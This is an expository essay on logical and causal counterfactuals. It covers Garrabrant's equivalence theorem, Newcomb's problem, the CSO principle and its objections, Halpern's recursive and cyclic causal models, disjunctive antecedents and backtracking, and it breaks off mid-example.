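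For a person this is only odd, since people sometimes act out of character. Suppose instead that her character is a program that outputs "two boxes", and that the predictor ran a copy of it. Intervening on the act does not change the program's output, so the counterfactual world does not contain a false sentence of arithmetic. But in that world the agent no longer does what her program outputs, while the predictor's copy still outputs "two boxes", so the opaque box stays empty. Changing the prediction would require intervening further upstream, on the output that the agent and the copy share.

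## When do the two constructions give the same worlds?

The optimal and causal constructions agree about Nixon's button, and both can produce the old-prediction world in Newcomb's problem. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant proved that they agree much more widely if the causal graph has to meet only weak requirements. His post, *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, is about logical counterfactuals. The antecedents are sentences in the language of PA, and any set of those sentences counts as a world, consistent or not. Garrabrant thinks nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals yet, so he does not define the correct C. He assumes only the two basic conditions, that φ belongs to C(φ) and that C(φ) is the actual world whenever φ is true.

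### Four equivalent conditions

For any such C, Garrabrant proves that these conditions are equivalent:

1. Some score f gives every world a real number, and C(φ) always scores higher than every other world that contains φ.
2. C fits some graph without loops.
3. C has no nontrivial cycle.
4. Some partial order of worlds always puts C(φ) above every other world that contains φ.

Conditions 1 and 4 are two versions of the optimal construction. A partial order is transitive and never puts a world above itself, but it may leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

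Condition 2 is the causal construction. We place every sentence at some point of the graph, and several sentences may share a point. Two worlds differ on a sentence if it belongs to one of them and not to the other. C fits the graph if it meets two requirements:

- Sentences at the same point have the same counterfactual world.
- Whenever C(φ) differs from the actual world on a sentence ψ, a chain of sentences leads along the arrows from φ's point to ψ, and C(φ) differs from the actual world on every sentence in the chain.

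So a change can reach ψ only through other changed sentences. If ψ is at the same point as φ, the chain is just ψ.

In condition 3, a cycle is a list of sentences φ₁, …, φₙ in which φ₂ belongs to C(φ₁), φ₃ belongs to C(φ₂), and so on up to φₙ, and φ₁ belongs to C(φₙ). The cycle is nontrivial if the worlds C(φ₁), …, C(φₙ) are not all the same.

### An example

Suppose r, p and q are the only false sentences we care about. The table lists the false sentences in each counterfactual world.

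| Antecedent | False sentences in its world | Score |
|---|---|---|
| r | r, p, q | 1 |
| p | p, q | 2 |
| q | q | 3 |

We give the actual world a score of 4 and every world not mentioned so far a score of 0. All three worlds in the table contain q, and C(q) has the highest score of the three. Two of them, C(p) and C(r), contain p, and C(p) has the higher score. Only C(r) contains r. So for each of q, p and r, the highest-scoring world that contains it is the right one.

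The graph r → p → q also fits. If we suppose r, then p changes, and this changes q. If we suppose p, then q changes but r does not. If we suppose q, neither of the others changes. The true sentences can all share one more point in the graph, because the counterfactual world for each of them is the actual world. If we draw arrows to that point from r, p and q, a counterfactual world can also leave out true sentences such as "not p".

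Now add another false sentence, s, and change C(q) so that the false sentences it contains are q, p and s. C(p) still contains p and q. Since C(q) contains p but is not C(p), any suitable score must put C(p) above C(q). But C(p) contains q and is not C(q), so the score must also put C(q) above C(p), which is impossible. A graph also fails, because it would need a path from q to p and another from p to q, which together make a loop. Placing p and q at the same point would remove the loop, but sentences at the same point must have the same world, and only C(q) contains s.

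### The proof

Garrabrant shows that condition 1 implies 2, 2 implies 3, 3 implies 4, and 4 implies 1.

If C(φ) always has the highest score among the worlds that contain φ, we can build a graph from the scores. The graph has one point for each world that C returns, and each sentence φ is placed at the point for C(φ). Every other point has an arrow to the point for the actual world. Among these other points, each world also has an arrow to every world with a higher score. No arrow leaves the actual world, and every arrow between the other points leads to a higher score, so the graph has no loops. Two sentences share a point only if C returns the same world for both, as the definition requires.

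We still have to check how changes spread. Suppose C(φ) differs from the actual world on ψ. Then φ is false, since otherwise C(φ) would be the actual world, and so the two worlds differ on φ too. There are three cases:

- If ψ is true, then C(ψ) is the actual world, and an arrow leads there from φ's point.
- If ψ is false and C(ψ) = C(φ), then φ and ψ share a point.
- If ψ is false and C(ψ) is a different world from C(φ), then C(φ) must contain ψ, because it differs from the actual world on ψ. C(ψ) is the best world containing ψ, so it scores higher than C(φ), and an arrow leads from φ's point to ψ's.

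Every cycle in a C that fits a loop-free graph is trivial. If one sentence in the cycle is true, that sentence's counterfactual world is the actual world, so the next sentence is also true. The same holds for every sentence round the cycle, so all the worlds are the actual world and the cycle is trivial. If all the sentences are false, each one is a change that appears in the world of the sentence before it. The graph must therefore have a path from each sentence's point to the next one's, and these paths together lead back to the start. Since the graph has no loops, all the sentences must be at one point, so they have the same world and the cycle is again trivial.

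**From the absence of nontrivial cycles to a partial order.** Among the worlds that C returns, we place C(φ) above every other world that contains φ, for each φ, and then add whatever transitivity requires. This gives a partial order unless some series of worlds leads back to its start, with each world above the next. In that case, the antecedents that put those worlds above one another would form a nontrivial cycle, which we have ruled out. Finally, we place every world that C returns above every world that it never returns. C(φ) is now above all other worlds that contain φ.

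**From a partial order to a score.** C returns one world for each sentence, and there are only countably many sentences, so we can list the worlds it returns as W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on. We go through the list in order and give each world a positive score, higher than the scores of all earlier worlds that it ranks above and lower than those of all earlier worlds that rank above it. Such a score always exists, because only finitely many worlds come earlier and there is always another number between any two. We give a score of 0 to every world that C never returns. C(φ) then scores higher than every other world containing φ, which completes the proof.

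The last step also shows that the dispute over whether Lewis's ordering must be total makes no difference here. If a partial order that leaves some worlds incomparable always selects C(φ), then so does some numerical score, which makes every pair of worlds comparable.

### What "causal" means in the theorem

The proof builds the graph from the score, so the graph's arrows need not represent causes or even mathematical explanations. Any two false antecedents whose worlds have different scores get an arrow between them, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about a program's output. "Causal" here means only that changes spread along arrows and that the arrows form no loop.

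In Newcomb's problem, Condition 2 allows an arrow that a causal decision theorist would reject, because the condition doesn't refer to time or physical influence. Suppose the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. Let r be "the agent takes one box", p "the predictor expected one box" and q "the opaque box is full". The table in the example then makes C(r) the accurate-predictor world, and the graph r → p → q has an arrow from the agent's choice to an earlier prediction.

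The old-prediction world fits the same graph. The graph limits where a change may spread but doesn't require it to spread, so C(r) could contain r as its only false sentence. If we list only false sentences, C(r) can be {r}, {r, p} or {r, p, q}, C(p) can be {p} or {p, q}, and C(q) must be {q}. Six different functions C therefore fit one graph, whereas a score allows only one. A recursive causal model also gives a single answer once we know the background, because it includes equations, which Garrabrant's graph lacks.

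A comment on Garrabrant's post identifies condition 4 with Lewis's account of counterfactuals. According to the comment, Pearl's objection is that Lewis's ordering is too arbitrary and should come from a deeper causal structure, which corresponds to condition 2. Condition 4 is closer to Stalnaker's account than to Lewis's, since it does not allow ties for first place. The theorem does not show which structure is deeper, because each can be constructed from the other.

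Another comment suggests reading the score as the time at which a world first diverges from the actual world, so that the best world is the one that diverges last. In the example, C(r) would diverge first and C(q) last, and the actual world never diverges. This resembles Lewis's preference for worlds that match the actual past for as long as possible. It also makes the link between scores and graphs easy to see, since causes usually come before their effects. But not every score measures divergence time. A world where only the agent's choice changes diverges later than one where the prediction changes too, so a score based on clock time selects the old-prediction world. Selecting the accurate-predictor world requires a different score.

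Arithmetic has no clock, so we would need another source for the arrows. One commenter suggests using a program that proves theorems. We would draw an arrow to each theorem from the sentences that the program used directly in its first proof of it, and supposing φ could then change only true sentences downstream of "not φ". The commenter points out some problems:

- The graph has no place for false sentences, which the program never proves.
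- If we add a false φ to the axioms and run the program again, it eventually proves a contradiction, and after that it can prove anything.
- Suppose φ is a counterexample to a general law. We would want the law to fail in C(φ), but if the program proved the law without going through individual cases, the law is not downstream of the case that φ denies.

Some rules of inference have two premises, such as the rule that derives B from A and "if A, then B". The graph can represent this rule with an arrow from each premise to B, and condition 2 requires only that a chain of changes reach B through one of the premises. The graph does not record that the rule needs both premises, which is another fact that only equations capture.

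The equivalence may also depend on treating worlds as sets of sentences. One commenter reworked the theorem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, so that worlds assign probabilities to sentences. In that version, fitting a graph still implied the other three conditions, but having a score no longer implied fitting a graph.

### Do the correct counterfactuals contain a cycle?

Garrabrant's theorem implies that one nontrivial cycle in the correct logical counterfactuals would show that neither construction could ever produce them. The simplest such cycle would consist of two sentences that have different counterfactual worlds, though each is clearly a counterfactual consequence of the other. Garrabrant leaves open whether the correct counterfactuals contain any nontrivial cycle.

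Philosophers have long debated the two-sentence case. A standard principle of conditional logic rules it out:

Suppose B would be true if A were true, and A would be true if B were true. Then anything that would be true if A were true would also be true if B were true.

This follows from Stalnaker's fourth condition on selection functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls the principle CSO and supports it with an example. Suppose that Ben would have gone to the party if Ann had gone, and that Ann would have gone if Ben had gone. Suppose also that the party would have been fun if Ann had gone. It seems to follow that it would have been fun if Ben had gone.

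We can also derive the principle from two weaker rules. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* defends both of them for sentences of the form "if A, normally B". *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* illustrates them with a racehorse called Fireball:

- If we expect rain tonight, and also expect Fireball to win tomorrow, we should still expect Fireball to win if we learn that it has rained.
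- If we expect rain tonight, and expect Fireball to win if it rains, we should expect Fireball to win.

In the party example, the first rule lets us add Ben's going to the supposition that Ann goes, so the party would have been fun if both had gone. Since Ann would have gone if Ben had, the second rule lets us remove Ann's going from the supposition. So the party would have been fun if Ben had gone.

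On Lewis's account, changing what counts as similar is not enough to avoid the principle. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, prove that it holds as long as "at least as close as" is transitive and every world is at least as close as itself.

Kocurek uses the same principle to connect the two readings of "my decision algorithm", as one fixed function and as whichever algorithm the agent runs. Suppose the agent is certain that it would run this fixed function under either reading. Then if the fixed function output "one box", so would whichever algorithm the agent runs, and vice versa. By a version of the principle for probabilities, everything else has the same probability under both suppositions, so both give the same expected utility. Kocurek considers the principle plausible here but does not claim that it holds for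 every antecedent, since it could fail, for example, when the antecedent supposes that the principle itself fails.

#### Longer cycles

The two-sentence principle doesn't rule out every nontrivial cycle. Suppose the false sentences in C(p) are p and q, those in C(q) are q and r, and those in C(r) are r and p. No two of these sentences are consequences of each other, but the three form a nontrivial cycle.

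This cannot happen with Stalnaker's consistent worlds. Let w be the closest world where "p or q or r" is true. At least one of the three is true in w, say p. "p or q or r" is also true in C(p), so the two-sentence principle implies that C(p) = w. Since q is true in C(p), the same reasoning gives C(q) = w, and then C(r) = w. The argument fails for Garrabrant's worlds because a set of sentences can contain "p or q or r" without containing any of p, q or r. Halpern finds that sentences with "or" matter in a similar way for a causal model whose three variables form a loop.

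*Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* introduces a rule called Loop for cycles of any length. If each sentence in a loop is a normal consequence of the one before, then under Loop, every sentence in it is a normal consequence of every other. The paper proves that a system of such conditionals obeys Loop and the paper's basic rules exactly when some model with a partial order of preference represents it. This is a close precedent for the equivalence of Garrabrant's conditions 3 and 4. The paper also gives a three-sentence example where the basic rules hold but Loop fails, so the two-sentence principle alone does not guarantee a transitive ranking.

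Loop doesn't use "and", "or" or "not", so it can apply even where those words don't behave as they do in ordinary logic. *Defeasible Reasoning on Concepts* (2024) uses this to extend the match between Loop and ordered models to reasoning about concepts. For the same reason, a condition like Loop suits Garrabrant's worlds, which need not follow any logical rules.

### Objections to the two-sentence principle

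In some apparent counterexamples, we change what we hold fixed partway through. McHugh and Klochowicz discuss one from Stalnaker, in which a cat sleeps beside the crown jewels. If the alarm had sounded, it would have woken the cat. If the cat had woken up, it would have walked among the jewels and set off the alarm. By the principle, if the alarm had sounded, the cat would have set it off, which seems wrong. Stalnaker replies that the premises belong to different contexts. We accept the first premise only if we ignore the possibility that the cat set off the alarm, but we need that possibility for the second. In Garrabrant's terms, we have combined two functions C, and neither needs to contain a nontrivial cycle.

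Andrew Bacon's example is harder to dismiss this way. Balls A and B rest on opposite slopes of a valley, and if either falls, it rolls across and knocks down the other. A light turns permanently green if A leaves its place first, and permanently red if B does. If A fell, B would fall, and if B fell, A would fall. But the light would be green if A fell and red if B fell, and we can accept all of this without changing context.

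McHugh and Klochowicz reply that the sentences leave out the times. If A fell at noon, B would fall a moment later, and if B fell at noon, A would fall a moment later. "A falls at noon" and "A falls a moment after noon" are different sentences, so there is no cycle. This seems right for the balls, but it would not help with sentences of arithmetic, which have no times. If two mathematical facts depended on each other in this way and had different side effects, they would form a nontrivial cycle.

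In Arif Ahmed's example, one assassin has orders to shoot C and then D, and another has orders to shoot D and then E. The police catch both assassins before they shoot anyone. If C had been shot, C and D would both have been shot, and E would have been safe. According to the principle, E would also have been safe if C and D had both been shot. Ahmed denies this, because the first assassin might have shot C while the second shot D and went on to E. He proposes that the antecedent should help determine which worlds are closest.

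*Reply to Ahmed* (Walters 2011) argues that E would have been safe. Only one assassin has to escape the police for C and D to be shot, so a world where both escape involves an unnecessary change. Walters also argues that Ahmed's reasoning conflicts with one of Ahmed's own premises. Suppose the second assassin would toss a coin after shooting D to decide whether to shoot E. Ahmed's reasoning suggests that if C and D had been shot, E might have been shot. But if C had been shot, D would have been too, so similar reasoning suggests that E might have been shot if C had been, which Ahmed needs to deny. Walters's reply seems convincing, because I find no reason in the example to let the second assassin escape when we suppose that C and D were shot but not when we suppose only that C was.

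McHugh and Klochowicz tested the principle with cases where time plays no part. In one, switches A and B can each be up, in the middle or down, and a light is on exactly when A is in the middle and B is not down. A shaded area covers the upper and middle positions of both switches. At present A is in the middle and B is down, so the light is off. Participants judged these sentences:

- If B were in the shaded area, both switches would be.
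- If both switches were in the shaded area, B would be.
- If B were in the shaded area, the light would be on.
- If both switches were in the shaded area, the light would be on.

Under the principle, the last sentence follows from the other three. The researchers recruited 80 native English speakers, excluded two for making too many errors, and gave them three scenarios with this structure. Participants judged each premise true in at least 225 of 240 responses, but judged the conclusion true in only 163. When they accepted all three premises, they rejected the conclusion 28% of the time. Half of the 78 participants did so at least once in a scenario where they also answered the control questions correctly.

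This is probably because "both switches" makes some people imagine moving A as well, although A is already in the shaded area. If A were up, the light would be off. People who rejected the conclusion also took longer to answer, as one would expect if they were considering more positions. A defender of the principle can say that the word "both" changes which facts people hold fixed, as in the case of the cat. McHugh and Klochowicz instead recommend giving up the similarity approach and favour McHugh's theory, in which we allow variation in whatever part of the world the antecedent is about. It is sometimes unclear which part that is, and this would explain why people disagree.

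The experiment is good evidence that English speakers do not always follow the principle, but weaker evidence about which counterfactuals an agent should use. An agent that lets A move under one description but not under another could value the same option differently depending on the description it uses.

*Figure and Ground in Conditionals* (McHugh 2024) gives an example where even the two antecedents have the same truth conditions. If Socrates resembled Adonis, both would be handsome, but if Adonis resembled Socrates, neither would be. Yet Socrates resembles Adonis exactly when Adonis resembles Socrates. If each counterfactual world contains both sentences, the two form a nontrivial cycle. We seem to use the grammar to decide whose looks to keep fixed. An agent could avoid the cycle by stating in the antecedent whose looks change, since "Socrates changes to look like Adonis" is not equivalent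 to "Adonis changes to look like Socrates".

In *Considering the Exceptions*, Simonelli argues against the second of the two Fireball rules as applied to indicative conditionals, such as "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". These conditionals can behave differently from counterfactuals, so his examples do not directly answer Garrabrant's question.

### Two agents that mirror each other

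Suppose two copies of a program both output "defect". Let p be "the first copy outputs 'cooperate'" and q be "the second copy outputs 'cooperate'". If the first copy had cooperated, it seems that the second would have too, and vice versa. The resulting cycle can look like a counterexample, but it is nontrivial only if C(p) and C(q) are different worlds.

If the copies run the same code on the same input, we can translate p and q into the same sentence of arithmetic, so C(p) and C(q) are the same. If the programs differ but always give the same output, C can still return one world in which both cooperate. The two sentences then share a point in the graph, and there is no loop.

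We could instead add a sentence o, which states that the algorithm behind both copies outputs "cooperate". Kocurek describes the output of an agent's algorithm as a kind of common cause of the agent's decision and the predictor's prediction. We can treat the copies similarly, with arrows from o to both p and q. Supposing o then changes both outputs. If supposing p changes only the first copy's output, q does not belong to C(p), so p and q do not form a cycle.

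A real counterexample would need a further difference between the two worlds. Suppose two programs always agree but reach their output by different calculations, and only the first relies on an intermediate result. Suppose also that this result would be different if the first program had cooperated, but not if the second had, and that if either program had cooperated, the other would have too. Then p and q would form a nontrivial cycle. Whether these counterfactuals are correct depends on which parts of a calculation we should change when we suppose that its output is different.

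## Where do the two constructions come apart?

Garrabrant's graph only limits where a change may spread, and several sentences may share a point in it. A recursive causal model is stricter because each variable has its own point in the graph and the equations determine exactly what changes. Under this stricter definition, every causal construction still matches some ordering of worlds, but some orderings match no causal model. If we also allow equations that form loops, some causal models match no ordering.

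### Recursive models and recursive orderings

In 1998 David Galles and Judea Pearl compared causal models with Lewis's closest worlds. They concluded that recursive models put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's account, so that "the very general concept of closest worlds is sufficient". According to Halpern, most researchers seem to have accepted this conclusion, and he found a version of it on Wikipedia in 2009.

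Halpern argues that Galles and Pearl's own results support the opposite conclusion, that recursive models do add a restriction. Galles and Pearl had shown that every recursive model satisfies reversibility but that closest worlds need not. Under this axiom, if W = w would lead to Y = y, and Y = y would lead to W = w, then both hold without our setting either. Pearl later told Halpern that he had meant to compare recursive models with recursive orderings of worlds, but he and Galles had not defined a recursive ordering.

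Halpern supplies a definition. He considers rankings in which each world gives every variable a value, every combination of values is a world, and no two worlds tie. Such a ranking is recursive if we can list the variables so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one, whatever other variables we have already set. He then proves that recursive models and recursive rankings make the same counterfactuals true, by showing how to turn each into the other:

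- **From equations to a ranking:** Keep the background as it is. For each intervention, solve the new equations and make the solution the closest world in which the antecedent holds. If a forest fire needs both lightning and a match, for example, the closest world without the match has lightning and no fire.
- **From a ranking to equations:** Take the variables in order. The first one keeps its actual value. For each later variable, go through every combination of values for the earlier ones, find the closest world with that combination, and copy the variable's value from it.

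The proof covers antecedents that join statements such as X = 1 with "and", but not with "or".

Our model of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's character influences both the prediction and her act, is recursive. Some ranking of worlds therefore gives each act the same payoff as the causal model does, and an agent who trusts that model would choose the same act with either construction.

### An ordering that matches no causal model

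Halpern also describes a ranking that is not recursive. The variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ can each be 0 or 1, and we write a world as a list of their values. The actual world is (0,0,0). The next closest is (1,0,0), then (1,1,1), and the other five worlds are further away.

| Antecedent | Closest world |
|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | (1,0,0) |
| X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1 | (1,1,1) |
| X₁ = 1 and X₃ = 1 | (1,1,1) |

With X₁ set to 1, setting X₂ to 1 makes X₃ equal 1, and setting X₃ to 1 makes X₂ equal 1. Reversibility then requires both to be 1 when X₁ alone is set to 1. But in the closest world where X₁ is 1, both are 0. Reversibility holds in every model whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, so no such model produces these worlds, even if its equations form a loop.

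These counterfactuals can describe a party. Let X₁ mean that the party happens, X₂ that Ann goes and X₃ that Ben goes. In fact there is no party. If there had been one, neither would have gone, but if either had gone to it, the other would have gone too. We might try the equations X₂ = min(X₁, X₃) and X₃ = min(X₁, X₂), so that each goes only if there is a party and the other goes. When we set X₁ to 1, these equations have two solutions, one where both stay at home and one where both go. The ranking selects the first because it is closer to the actual world, but the equations don't determine which one holds.

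Since these worlds come from an ordering, they contain no nontrivial cycle, so by Garrabrant's theorem they fit a loop-free graph. In that graph, the sentences "X₂ = 1" and "X₃ = 1" share a point because the closest world for each is (1,1,1), and an arrow runs from that point to "X₁ = 1". A graph of variables would need arrows in both directions between X₂ and X₃, which would form a loop.

### A causal model that matches no ordering

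With loops, a causal model can also produce worlds that no ordering fits. Halpern's example again has three variables with values 0 and 1. Written in words, the equations are:

- X₁ is 1 exactly when X₃ is 1 and X₂ is 0.
- X₂ is 1 exactly when X₁ is 1 and X₃ is 0.
- X₃ is 1 exactly when X₂ is 1 and X₁ is 0.

The only solution is (0,0,0), so this is the actual world. If we set X₁ to 1 and drop its equation, X₃ is 0, because it can be 1 only if X₁ is 0. X₂ is then 1, because X₁ is 1 and X₃ is 0. The other two cases work the same way.

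| Intervention | Resulting world | Which other variable becomes 1? |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | (1,1,0) | X₂ |
| X₂ = 1 | (0,1,1) | X₃ |
| X₃ = 1 | (1,0,1) | X₁ |

Halpern checks that every other intervention also has exactly one solution. But the three worlds in the table form a nontrivial cycle. The world for X₁ = 1 has X₂ = 1, the world for X₂ = 1 has X₃ = 1, and the world for X₃ = 1 has X₁ = 1.

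We can also see directly why no ranking works. The worlds (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) both have X₁ = 1, and the intervention on X₁ selects (1,1,0), so (1,1,0) must rank higher. Similarly, the intervention on X₃ requires (1,0,1) to rank above (0,1,1), and the intervention on X₂ requires (0,1,1) to rank above (1,1,0). These requirements form a cycle, so each world would have to rank above itself.

The previous section gave an argument that consistent worlds can't form a cycle like this. It began with the closest world where at least one of the three sentences is true. The argument fails here, even though the worlds are all consistent, because a causal model has no world for "X₁ = 1 or X₂ = 1 or X₃ = 1". An intervention replaces equations with fixed values, and this antecedent doesn't specify which variable to set.

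Galles and Pearl showed that causal models satisfy all but one of Lewis's axioms. They dismissed the remaining one as irrelevant because it has "or" in an antecedent, which their language could not express. Halpern traces their mistake to this dismissal, since a proof can need sentences with "or" even if it begins and ends with sentences that lack it. He derives the impossibility of the three-variable cycle from standard axioms for counterfactuals. The derivation requires the axiom that if C would hold if A did, and C would hold if B did, then C would hold if "A or B" did.

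Once loops are allowed, neither construction includes the other. The party worlds fit an ordering but no model with unique solutions, while the three-variable cycle fits such a model but no ordering. Zhang, Lam and de Clercq found that reversibility prevents cycles of two variables but not longer ones such as this one.

### Do loops like this exist?

Halpern doubts that the three-variable model describes anything real. He knows of no interesting real situation that requires a model with loops in which every intervention still has a unique solution, and he finds it hard to verify that a model has this property. He suspects that such models are not good models of causation.

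Physics does contain feedback. The pressure and volume of a gas, for example, each depend on the other. Halpern suggests two ways to deal with this. One is to add time, so that the pressure now affects the volume a moment later, which may remove the loop. The other is to accept that an intervention can have several solutions and to treat them as tied closest worlds, as Lewis allows. In the party example, the world where both stay at home and the world where both go would then count as closest. Halpern conjectures that the feedback models people need in practice will fit closest worlds.

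Jiji Zhang made some progress on this in 2012 with two conditions on a causal model. First, the equations must always have at least one solution. Second, if some solution after setting X = x has Y = y, then also setting Y = y must not add any solutions. A model meets both conditions exactly when it satisfies the counterparts of Lewis's axioms that its language can express. But every model with unique solutions, including the three-variable one, meets both conditions, so they don't guarantee an ordering.

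Park and colleagues count the ban on loops among the stringent assumptions of existing frameworks. Adding time also cannot remove a loop among sentences of arithmetic, so Halpern's doubt about loops in physical systems is weak evidence that the correct logical counterfactuals contain no loops.

### Suppositions with "or"

Closest-world rules handle "or" without difficulty, but interventions need an extra rule, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

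Briggs proposed an axiom for counterfactuals with disjunctive antecedents in *Interventionist counterfactuals* (2012). Under this axiom, B would hold if "A or A′" were true exactly when B would hold after we made A true, after we made A′ true, and after we made both true. Halpern and Pass see no clear reason to accept the axiom, and Briggs acknowledges that it supports an inference most authors reject, from "if A or A′ were true, B would be true" to "if A were true, B would be true".

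The inference often seems right. Suppose the light would be on if either the left or the right switch were up. Then it should be on if the left switch were up. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from McKay and van Inwagen. It may be true that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. It doesn't follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Closest worlds give the right result if the worlds where Spain joins the Axis are closer. Briggs's axiom makes the first claim about Spain false, because Spain would not have fought for the Axis if we had made it fight for the Allies.

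Another example causes trouble for both approaches. A light is on when switches A and B are in the same position, and both are now up. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) asked people about two sentences:

- If either switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off.
- If switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off.

People were much more willing to accept the first sentence than the second. The two antecedents are logically equivalent, so any closest-world rule must give both sentences the same truth value. Briggs's axiom makes the first sentence false, because the light would be on if both switches were down. The *Encyclopedia* notes that the difference in acceptance may depend on the exact wording.

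#### Not taking an action

A negative antecedent can be equivalent to an "or" statement. For example, if X can be 0, 1 or 2, "X is not 0" means "X is 1 or 2". Halpern and Pass define a counterfactual with such an antecedent as true in a causal model if some way of setting the variables it mentions makes both the antecedent and the consequent true. If Y always equals X, and X is in fact 0, then "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true under this definition. They can't both be true when evaluated at the closest worlds where X is not 0, because no world has both values of Y. Halpern and Pass call their definition somewhat ad hoc, but they use it to show that their general definition of causation agrees with the earlier one for causal models.

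Halpern and Pass illustrate the practical difference with Bob, who is in a room with a bomb. He can run away or try to defuse it by entering a secret 100-digit number. He runs, and the bomb explodes. According to the standard definition for causal models, his running away caused the explosion, because entering the right number would have prevented it. If we use the closest world instead, the answer depends on which number he would have entered. Halpern and Pass think this is more reasonable when he doesn't know the number, although they prefer the standard answer if the number has only one digit.

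The same difference affects decisions. The option "stay and enter a number" looks excellent if we judge it by the best number Bob could enter, but nearly worthless if he would enter one at random. He can avoid the problem by treating each number as a separate option.

#### Averaging over the alternatives

Another way to handle "or" is imaging, which moves each world's probability to its closest worlds where the antecedent holds. Pearl tests it on a diner who regrets a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wishes he had told the taxi driver to choose either of the town's two other restaurants instead. Suppose there are two types of driver:

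| Type of driver | Share of drivers | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 90% | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

Drivers go to restaurant 1 with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. If we rule out restaurant 1 and keep the ratio of the other two, restaurant 2 gets probability 0.5. Imaging instead keeps each driver's type fixed. Type 1 drivers still go to restaurant 3, and type 2 drivers now all go to restaurant 2, which gets probability 0.9.

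Both calculations make assumptions about how drivers behave when they have fewer choices. Imaging assumes that each type of driver still chooses between the remaining restaurants in the same ratio as before. If we don't know whether they do, Pearl's structural account gives only a range, from the expected quality of restaurant 2 to that of restaurant 3. Pearl regards the lack of a single number as a useful warning. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, argues more generally that complex antecedents often don't give enough information to determine an intervention. Rosella and Sprenger (2022), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, instead calculate the probability of the consequent from the modified models in which the antecedent is true.

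An agent that describes each option completely can avoid "or" in its antecedents. But it still has to decide whether its counterfactuals should obey rules about "or", because Halpern's cycle shows that such rules also affect antecedents that don't contain "or".

#### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

Briggs also extended interventions to sentences such as "if A were true, then if B were true, C would be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a loyal and accurate soldier shoots a prisoner on a captain's order. It is true that if the soldier had shot, then even if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died. The soldier did shoot, but it is false that the prisoner would have died if the captain hadn't given the order, because the soldier would not have fired.

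Interventions give the same answers. Setting the soldier's act to "shoot" cuts the arrow from the order to the act, so cancelling the order afterwards makes no difference. But the arrow is still there in the actual situation. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains that this conflicts with Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts, which always let us infer a counterfactual's consequent when its antecedent is true. He develops a different theory of closeness that accommodates such cases.

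The conflict also affects our second basic condition, that C(φ) is the actual world when φ is true. Setting a variable to its actual value leaves the plain facts unchanged, but it removes an arrow, which can change some counterfactuals. The condition can therefore fail if worlds contain counterfactuals as well as plain facts.

### Backtracking

An intervention in a recursive model never changes anything upstream of the variable we set, but a closest-world rule can backtrack if the ranking allows it.

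Halpern and Pass show that both kinds of reasoning can use the same equations. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and breaks it. A background variable determines who throws. If we intervene to stop Billy from throwing, Suzy still throws and the bottle breaks. But we can also rank worlds so that the closest world where Billy doesn't throw has a different background, in which neither of them throws. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its breaking.

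To exclude backtracking, we add the background to the antecedent and ask what would have happened if Billy had not thrown and the background had been the same. We can also fix only some of the earlier variables. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. We could then ask what would have happened if she had taken one box and had the same character, or if she had taken one box and the predictor had made no error. The opaque box would still be empty in the first case if the predictor's error variable is also unchanged, but it would be full in the second if her character may change.

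Recent work develops backtracking as a method in its own right. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) keeps the equations and gives more probability to alternative backgrounds that are closer to the actual one. This avoids the criticism that interventions are "small miracles" that override causal laws. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) points out two problems with backtracking. The antecedent may be impossible under every available background, which leaves the counterfactual undefined, and changing the background may alter facts unrelated to the antecedent. *Transporting the Past* (2026) treats backtracking and interventions as complementary, with interventions suited to questions about what would follow from hypothetical manipulations.

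The first of these drawbacks matters for an agent whose character allows only one act. If no background in the model leads her to take one box, backtracking gives no world for that option, but intervention still gives one.

#### Small miracles without interventions

Closest worlds can also do some of what interventions do. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each world by its facts and its causal rules. One world is at least as close to the actual world as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the rules.

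In one example, pressing a key makes a video game character jump. No one has pressed it, and the character is standing still. In one of the closest worlds where someone pressed the key, the rule holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule fails and the character stays still. Neither world is closer, because the first preserves more rules and the second more facts. So if someone had pressed the key, the character *might* have jumped. If we add to the antecedent that the rule still holds, the character *would* have jumped.

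Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues use this approach to recover Halpern's definition of an actual cause without interventions. But the antecedent has to state which rules to keep, so the modeller still needs the causal information that an intervention would use.

#### How much do two worlds share?

Park and colleagues object to Lewis and Pearl's shared assumption that a counterfactual world should be as similar as possible to the actual one apart from the supposed change. They use a probability space that covers both worlds, and the modeller chooses how much the two share.

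They illustrate this with a student who skipped a revision class and failed an exam. In their example, the joint probabilities of this and each possible counterfactual result are:

| Counterfactual world | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attends the class | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Skips the class | 0.02 | 0.10 |

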